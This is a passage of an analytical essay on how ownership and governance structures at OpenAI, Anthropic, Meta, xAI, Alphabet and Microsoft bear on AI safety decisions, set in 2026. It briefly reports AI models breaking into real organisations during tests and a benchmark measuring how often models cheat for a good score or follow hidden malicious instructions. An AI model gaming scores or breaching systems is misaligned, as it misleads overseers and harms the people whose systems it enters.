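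Not For Private Gain counts the Hugging Face incident as a warning sign about the charity's oversight. The committee's power to halt a release is of limited use when a model does damage during testing. OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved some of its work into the groups that build the models. One argument for the change, given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a separate team's warnings are easy to ignore. It is hard to judge from outside whether the engineers' own managers will listen more closely.

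The pauses after public incidents are weak evidence of the charity's control, because almost any company would have paused. Suppose the safety committee is equally likely to be effective or decorative. If OpenAI would pause after a break-in 95% of the time with an effective committee and 85% of the time with a decorative one, a pause raises the probability that the committee is effective from 50% to only 53%. The two formal delays Kolter testified to are stronger evidence. If an effective committee had a 60% chance of asking for them and a decorative one 15%, his testimony alone raises the probability from 50% to 80%. These percentages are guesses, and the 80% would be lower if both delays lasted only a few days.

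The committee's records would be better evidence. If the committee asked for the summer's pauses before managers proposed them, or before outsiders learned of the incidents, the structure deserves much of the credit. A refusal that the chief executive opposed would be more convincing, since a committee that has met no resistance may have asked only for what managers were willing to grant. It would also help to know how OpenAI behaves when a rival is ahead and there is no outside scrutiny. In September 2026 its main competitors were also calling for a slower pace, so it had less to lose by waiting.

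The listing could publicly test the Foundation's control. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. The Foundation's directors would then have to choose between keeping their own powers and getting a higher share price, and most of them also sit on the board of the company selling the shares.

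## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a stock market listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year as a for-profit business. They therefore needed a way to take investors' money without letting investors decide how careful the company would be.

At first, Anthropic's founders could choose backers who shared their concern about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to AI safety research, also took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to reduce risks from AI, bought a stake of roughly 8%. FTX then went bankrupt, and it sold the stake in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its creditors wanted cash, and the buyers did not have to share the founders' concern about safety. Friendly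 investors can die, go bankrupt or change their minds, so the founders needed a protection that did not depend on who owned the shares.

### Trustees with no shares

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial interest in the company and elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon. The trust's right to elect directors was to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board.

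Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. More recent trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The newsletter thezvi, which published a long commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Someone like Bernanke can probably tell whether a chief executive is being honest with him, but to judge whether a model might escape its developers' control, he would have to rely on other people, many of them Anthropic staff.

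The trust was slow to use its power. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that its appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, as a director. The majority lasted about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months before the listing, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him, only because the trustees had not filled the empty seat.

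### The clause that let investors override the trust

Originally, a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe in case the design had unexpected flaws. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power and mentions an alternative route that depended on majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. The threshold had risen to 85% by late 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

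Critics worried that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, would use the clause. Anthropic's lawyer replied that neither company held voting shares. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch objected more broadly that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not easily settle this because the trust agreement was secret. The company's charter did not let other shareholders cancel the trust's stock without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October, when Anthropic was already courting investors for its listing.

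The 85% threshold protected the trust well against outsiders, because holders of just over 15% of the votes could save it, and the founders together probably held more than that. The clause was therefore most dangerous to the trustees if the founders also opposed them.

### Five classes of shares

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. It revised the filing in November. Anthropic's share classes separate voting power from economic ownership more thoroughly than Meta's or Alphabet's do. The table is based on Financial Express and thezvi.

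| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
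| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold all its shares, they would gain votes, but the same 49.9% of the vote would then be split among more people. Issuing new shares does not reduce the founders' voting power either.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its stock, worth about $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation, into a fund that can give to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The fund will hold Class N shares, so whoever runs it gets no extra votes.

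Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. An engineer who pledges half of her stock can vote on the protected matters, while a colleague who keeps all of his has little or no vote. The idea is presumably that people who are giving their money away will be less tempted by a higher share price.

Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic as it prepared to list, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. That is one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The seven founders together own about 22% of Class A. If they vote those shares as well as the special share, they cast 50.1% plus 22% of the remaining 49.9%, or about 61% of the general vote, which is enough to comfortably outvote all other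 shareholders combined.

### Who picks the seven directors

The listing also changed who elects the board. The left column below describes the position in early October, according to loops, and the right column describes it after the listing.

| Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|
| Two directors elected by ordinary shareholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Three directors elected by Founder LLC and Class A holders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a third still unnamed in September) |
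| One elected by investors with preferred shares (Yasmin Razavi) | No separate seat for investors |
| Four elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and an empty seat) | Four elected by the trust, one of them only with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

Venture investors therefore lost the board seat they had bargained for. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the founders effectively control three seats and the trust has the other four.

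The trust's majority is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on a seat that needs the nominating committee's consent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic expects to use the exemption, so the committee will include at least one director who isn't independent. The trust's right to choose a majority may therefore let company insiders influence who fills the seat that completes it.

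### When founders disagree or leave

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own, and a majority decides how to cast the 50.1%. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member of the LLC.

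If the founders cannot reach a majority, the special share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This gives public shareholders much more influence, but only while the founders are divided. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a merger that 60% of the Class A votes favour, 60% of the special share's votes also go in favour.

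A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. With three left, two people could still cast 50.1% of the votes together. The Class E shares expire along with the founders' share, and the trust would then have the most power in the company.

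The limit on share sales helps keep control with people who still have a lot to lose from a disaster.

### Who can abolish the trust

NPR reported after the listing that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. According to thezvi, which relied on the October version of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita also told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees.

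These descriptions are consistent if the founders' special share does not count in the second vote. If it did count, the seven founders could supply the majority without the staff.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion, about ten times one founder's stake. If all of it carries votes, it amounts to 32% of Class A. Together with the founders' 22%, that would make about 54%, enough to abolish the trust without outside investors' support. However, the estimate may already include the founders' shares, and some employees' stock may not carry votes yet. In that case, employees and founders would need outside support, unless Class E votes filled the gap.

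The change has made the trust safer from investors. Even if pension funds and index funds held every share that the founders and staff do not, and voted unanimously to abolish the trust, one founder's refusal could stop them. The change may also have made the trust more vulnerable to insiders, who once needed 85% of the votes on the main route and now need a bare majority.

The seven people who must all agree to dissolve the trust have worked together for years and would discuss the decision first, so unanimity may be easier to reach than it sounds. If each had an 80% chance of wanting to dissolve the trust, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time if they decided independently, but close to 80% of the time if they always ended up on the same side.

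### A dispute over a delay

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who has the authority to say no when safety and commercial pressure conflict. For example, Anthropic's trustees might want two more months of tests on a finished model that is much better than its rivals' models, while the founders want to release it on Monday.

The trustees cannot order a delay. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They might not hear about the release in time, either. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, but the examples loops gives are transfers of a very capable model or of a majority of the shares, which would not obviously cover an ordinary launch.

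The trustees' best chance is to persuade the directors they elected. If all four of those directors vote for the tests, the motion passes by four votes to three, and the board can either instruct Amodei to wait or replace him. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they could justify the lost revenue by citing the danger to other people. But the trustees lose the vote if even one of the four sides with the founders. If each director had a 90% chance of siding with the trustees, independently of the others, the chance that all four would do so is only about two in three.

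If a director sides with the founders, the trustees can remove and replace that director, though probably too late to stop Monday's release. For one of the seats, they would need the nominating committee's approval. The power to replace directors is more useful over years, because trustees who pick cautious directors will seldom have to argue with them.

If the four hold firm, the founders can ask shareholders to dissolve the trust, which is Tallarita's main worry. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to "hold off for a couple of months", the founders and employees might join forces and neutralise the trustees' rights. But a listed company usually needs several weeks to organise a shareholder vote, so most of the two months might pass before the founders won. They would also have to explain publicly why they were abolishing a body they had created to restrain themselves. Dissolving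 the trust would work much better against an open-ended delay than against a short one.

The founders can also put pressure on the board more quickly by resigning. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no votes but got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and if they and the founders left, the board might have little left to govern.

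Public shareholders could do little in this scenario except sell. Their pressure on Anthropic is indirect and depends on how soon it needs more money. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. The listing and the private sale alongside it added about $107 billion. Together, the cash and the new money cover only about a quarter of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports an expectation that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience, and a long delay would make that request harder.

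### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter think guardians like these endanger both investors and the mission. They compare them with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker known for its political campaigns. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement created the board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. The board chose its own members, so Unilever could not simply replace people it disagreed with.

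The arrangement was fairly peaceful for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response, and in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept the ice cream on sale. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024, saying Unilever had stopped it from speaking about Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in 2025 because he believed the brand had lost its independence.

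Unilever's shareholders had paid for a political decision they had no part in, and the guardians had still failed to get what they wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that nobody can correct a guardian that chooses its own successors and has no money at stake. Such a guardian may sacrifice a great deal of other people's money for very little good, and the owners will look for ways around it.

Ben & Jerry's guardians were in a weaker position than Anthropic's trustees. They had a contract with the parent company but no control of its board, whereas the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's trustees also have a narrower job. People can support Ben & Jerry's social mission and still disagree about Israel, while almost everyone at Anthropic says that the company should hold back a dangerous model. They may disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous, and unaccountable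 guardians could then hold back a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust if it went badly wrong. They wrote before the founders' share became public. Investors can no longer end the trust without the founders, so the feature Fried and Reiter preferred is mostly gone. By their reasoning, Anthropic's public shareholders should be more worried than its private ones were. Someone who mainly fears investor pressure could find the same change reassuring.

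### Is it a power grab?

The Guardrails Alliance accuses Anthropic of a power grab. The charge fits the founders' share better than the trust. Seven people with about 22% of the ordinary votes gave themselves a permanent majority on general matters just before inviting the public to invest. They can now block any merger or takeover and decide three board seats, and no one can vote them out of Founder LLC for poor judgement.

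Anthropic replies in the prospectus that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also concedes that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the arrangement may lower the value of the shares. Investors could read all this before they bought, so they have little reason to claim they were misled. The public has more reason to object, because it bears the risk of an accident and never agreed to the arrangement.

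The founders could have kept more power if that had been all they wanted. Musk and Zuckerberg control the boards of their companies, while Anthropic's founders let a body they do not control elect most of their board. No single founder controls the special share, either. The structure suggests that the founders distrust investors and, to some extent, themselves, but they kept a way to remove the trustees if this limit on their power became inconvenient.

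### Billionaires with a pledge

If a safety decision lowered the share price by 10%, a founder with $23 billion of stock would lose $2.3 billion. Because the founder has pledged to give away 80%, only about $460 million of that would come out of what they plan to keep. The 20% they keep is worth about $4.6 billion, enough that further gains would hardly change how they live.

The pledge is therefore good evidence that the founders are not driven by a wish to spend the money on themselves. It is weaker evidence that they will be careful, since they may want more money to give away. It also does nothing to reduce the appeal of winning, because a person can give away every dollar and still badly want to be the one who built the most important technology of the century.

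Anthropic's staff had chances to sell shares before the listing. In 2025, when the company had more than 800 employees and was worth $61.5 billion, it offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. With the listing, staff can see by the end of the day how a decision has affected the value of their shares. Tallarita expects investors to press the company when a safety decision lowers the share price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos" inside the company.

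Wealth could also make a researcher braver. Someone with $10 million can refuse to work on a launch she thinks is reckless because she doesn't need her salary. But most of the workforce joined after the company became successful, and some of them surely came for the shares.

### What Anthropic has given up

Motives are easier to judge from decisions that cost money. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The decision is weak evidence of its willingness to accept losses, since a company that sells mainly to businesses might have made the same choice for profit.

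Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos is better evidence. In April 2026 the company found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and it let only selected partners use it. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. For about two months, Anthropic had kept a product that many customers would have paid for off the open market. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed about the delay, and that they felt they were "leading the pack". A company in the lead loses the least by waiting, so the decision does not show what Anthropic would do from second place. It also does not show what the trustees would do if the founders were impatient.

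Anthropic had already begun to answer the first of these questions in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it thinks its models need. Anthropic had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change writes the "better us than a rival" argument into company policy and removes the promise when keeping it would hurt Anthropic most. Neither the trust nor the benefit corporation's duties prevented the change.

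In the same month Anthropic took a large commercial risk over a different principle by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security", a label that could deter customers who also work for the military. A court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir since late 2024, so it was not refusing military work in general. Kreps questioned how the Palantir partnership fits a company that says it works for humanity.

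The dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic risking revenue for its stated values. Investors still valued the company at $965 billion before it filed to go public a few months later. The valuation does not prove that they approved of the refusal, since they may have disliked it and invested anyway because sales were growing so fast. The dispute also concerns what customers may do with a model, and a founder who is firm about surveillance could still take chances with an untested system.

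On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These measures, like OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in, are weak evidence of unusual caution.

### Pacing the frontier, before and after the listing

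In September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, but it did not promise to slow down alone.

The prospectus that followed a month later was more guarded. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will accept the evaluators, but any slowdown in development must involve the whole industry. The newsletter adds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and that, for the public's benefit, it may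 delay or abandon opportunities.

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to leave out any promise of costly restraint that the company might later break. The guarded wording therefore does not prove that Amodei's essay was insincere, but it does show that Anthropic was prepared to be held to little of what the essay said.

Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next model's training. Anthropic did this without any rival agreeing to match it, although on thezvi's reading it had told investors that the industry must take such steps together.

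A six-week delay may be a bigger setback than it sounds. According to NPR, the research organisation METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. At that pace, six weeks of progress would equal three months of progress at the old rate. The actual loss is smaller because the delay covers only the first stage of one model's training, and researchers can keep working on other things.

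This decision and the refusal to the Pentagon are the hardest of Anthropic's 2026 decisions to explain by profit alone. Both are evidence about the founders, but because neither required the trustees to overrule anyone, they are almost no evidence of what the trust could do against founders who wanted to go faster.

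## Companies without a mission guardian: Meta, SpaceX, Alphabet and Microsoft

Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without its charity, or Anthropic without its trust, so the nearest comparison is with developers that have no mission guardian. Founders control Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, while institutions hold most of Microsoft's shares.

### Meta: a founder nobody can outvote

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, and he has used this control to spend heavily. In October 2022 Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day after the company forecast more spending on virtual reality and AI. They fell by about 11% in April 2024 and again in October 2025, both times after Meta raised its spending plans, mainly for AI. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs after the 2022 fall, so he responds to the share price, but he soon began raising the AI budget again.

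Those investors were worried about money, so if they had got their way, Meta would have built AI more slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. Zuckerberg could just as easily use his voting control to have Meta fund a year of extra testing.

Some outside shareholders wanted more caution on child safety than Zuckerberg did. They raised the issue at annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted, according to The Straits Times. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of making Facebook and Instagram addictive to children and hiding the risks. Meta denied this but agreed to settle in August 2026, in the second week of the trial.

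NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta would pay the $17 billion over ten years. Meta put the total at about $18 billion, with $5.3 billion of it tied to similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent could lift. An independent auditor would have broad access to the company and could talk directly to the states' attorneys general.

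The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* predicts that these changes will affect Meta's products more than the payment will. It also cites an internal document from the trial showing that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which the head of Instagram had promoted publicly. The settlement, which needed the judge's approval, would let the states act directly against such misleading claims.

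Ordinary shareholders might also have chosen to delay if they had controlled the vote instead of Zuckerberg. At a discount rate of 7%, payments of $1.7 billion a year for ten years are worth about $12 billion today, and Meta made a profit of $62 billion in 2024 alone. If keeping teenagers on the apps for longer earned more than the settlement and the legal fees cost, an owner who cared only about money had no reason to stop.

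Shareholders can also sue a founder they can't outvote. One group accused Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders of failing to protect users' data and asked for $8 billion. The defendants settled for $190 million before Zuckerberg had to testify, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*, and their liability insurance paid, so the threat of such a suit probably does little to make a founder careful.

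In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed one of its Muse AI models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was suggesting then that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Even so, Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed a model that year, and it did so without a charity or trust to guard its mission.

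### xAI: a public purpose for about a year

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. When he started xAI in 2023, he registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. It gave up that status after about a year, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, and became an ordinary company. No trust or charity had to approve the change. That same year, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable form. Few outsiders seem to have noticed xAI's change until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

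In February 2026 Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI's holding company owed billions of dollars and had little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. On its own, xAI would have had to keep persuading lenders and investors to fund it. Now it can draw on the profits of SpaceX's rocket and satellite business, and people who buy SpaceX shares for its rocket business also fund AI.

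The listing in June left Musk in control, and shareholders who object may find it hard to sue. SpaceX moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can sue directors on its behalf. At the merger valuation, 3% of SpaceX would be worth $37.5 billion, a stake only a few institutions could own. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to bring a claim that directors neglected the public benefit.

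xAI is therefore the clearest case of a founder who says he fears AI and has almost nobody to answer to. Its chatbot, Grok, spread sexualised images of real people, including minors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure that linked dangerous test results to decisions about release.

### Alphabet: promises that the founders could drop

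Before Google's 2004 listing, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in a letter to investors that Google was not a conventional company and would give up some short-term gains to do good in the world. Their motto was "Don't be evil." They also warned that unequal voting rights would give people who bought shares little say in the company. The letter resembles Anthropic's prospectus in spirit, but Page and Brin created no outside body to hold them to their promises.

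The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, later tried to get such a body. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold their shares and DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power.

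In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who by then ran Google's main AI research, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind about the danger of leaving military AI to others, but nobody outside the company had the power to question the decision.

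A mission guardian might not have preserved the pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic still refuses some of those uses.

Alphabet's shareholders do have a financial reason for caution that Anthropic's lack, because a court could seize Alphabet's other businesses after an accident. In the hypothetical release, suppose those businesses are worth 3,000 (in billions of dollars), which is realistic for a company worth about $4 trillion in January 2026. If the accident happens, the victims take everything, so the release is worth

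97% × (1,100 + 3,000) = 3,977.

Waiting is worth 4,000, so even selfish shareholders would wait. But Google's other businesses also give it a reason to hurry, since people who ask a rival's chatbot may stop using Google's search engine. If a delay cost those businesses just 1% of their value, waiting would be worth 3,970, and the shareholders would prefer release.

### Microsoft: procedures instead of a guardian

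Microsoft has no founder in control, so ordinary shareholders have more power over its directors than they do at Meta, SpaceX or Alphabet. Judging by what companies publish, it also has the most elaborate internal rules for AI of any large American company. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes how they work. The Aether Committee, a group of about 40 senior researchers and engineers, drafts principles, and a Responsible AI Standard turns these into rules that products must meet before release. By early 2025 more than 400 employees worked on responsible AI, about half of them full-time in a central office.

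Microsoft staff must submit higher-risk uses of AI for a special review, which can go up to the chief executive. The reviewers had received more than 900 submissions by early 2025. A council led by two senior executives meets every quarter and reports through the chief executive to a committee of the board. Outside certifiers have checked how Microsoft manages one product, its Copilot office assistant, but no outsider can order the company to hold back a model.

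Procedures only help if staff follow them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft first denied the claim and then confirmed it. The test took place in 2022, before most of the current rules were in force.

Microsoft may publish so much because its investors and business customers like to see evidence of good management. Meta has mostly the same institutional investors but publishes much less. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* reports that Meta's 2025 annual filing covered AI risk in a single sentence, about the chance that its AI projects would fail. The slides suggest that Meta thinks its opponents could use its disclosures in court.

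### How outsiders grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas: testing for risks, current harms, written safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance, and openness. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0. It did not grade Microsoft.

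The table adds each developer's ownership to these scores and to those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Ownership and control in mid-2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with a trust that elects directors | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private, under a charity's control | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which its founders control | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
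| Meta | Listed, under Zuckerberg's control | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, which is listed | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, under Musk's control | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Private, under its founder's control | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Private, with venture investors | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

No company scored higher than D+ for its plans to control extreme risks, and Meta and xAI both failed in that area.

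Companies earn higher grades for openness as well as safety. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places, partly because the institute gives credit for answering. It admits that it cannot easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, said the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, co-founded the institute but is not one of the graders.

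Another rating ranks the companies differently. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published tests of how AI models behave when they act on their own. One measured how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's newest model cheated 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for an xAI model and 62.8% for a Google model. But Google had the two best models at resisting hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI did best on the cheating test, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. The start-up says it pays for its public tests itself.

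### Do the grades follow ownership?

The two developers with mission guardians have the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. If scores were unrelated to ownership, the probability of this would be 1 in 36 among nine companies, and 1 in 10 among the five American developers, which are easier to compare.

The result is partly circular, because the experts' governance grades take into account whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit. But the order stays the same without the governance grades. The letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. Anthropic keeps a clear lead, but OpenAI, which a charity controls, is barely ahead of Google DeepMind, whose founders failed to get a similar structure.

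The founders' beliefs could explain the top of the table just as well. People worried about AI started Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which take the first three places. But Musk has warned about AI for longer than most, and his company xAI failed. DeepMind and xAI are the two American developers that had worried founders but no guardian, and their scores average 1.33, almost the same as Meta's 1.32.

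More data would not help much unless it included different kinds of companies. A guardian exists only where worried founders created one, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and designed their trust with OpenAI's problems in mind. Researchers would learn more from a developer whose founder was not worried but had to accept a guardian, but no such developer exists.

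Another way to test whether ownership affects a company's score is to compare the score before and after its owners change. SpaceX took over xAI between the two editions, and xAI's score fell by about half a point. But Musk controlled xAI before and after the takeover, and xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire. The institute added two measures of current harm in the later edition, which may have lowered xAI's score because of Grok's images. Meta's score rose with no change in control. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, so the grades cannot yet show any effect of going public.

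### One accord, six kinds of owner

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AP reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

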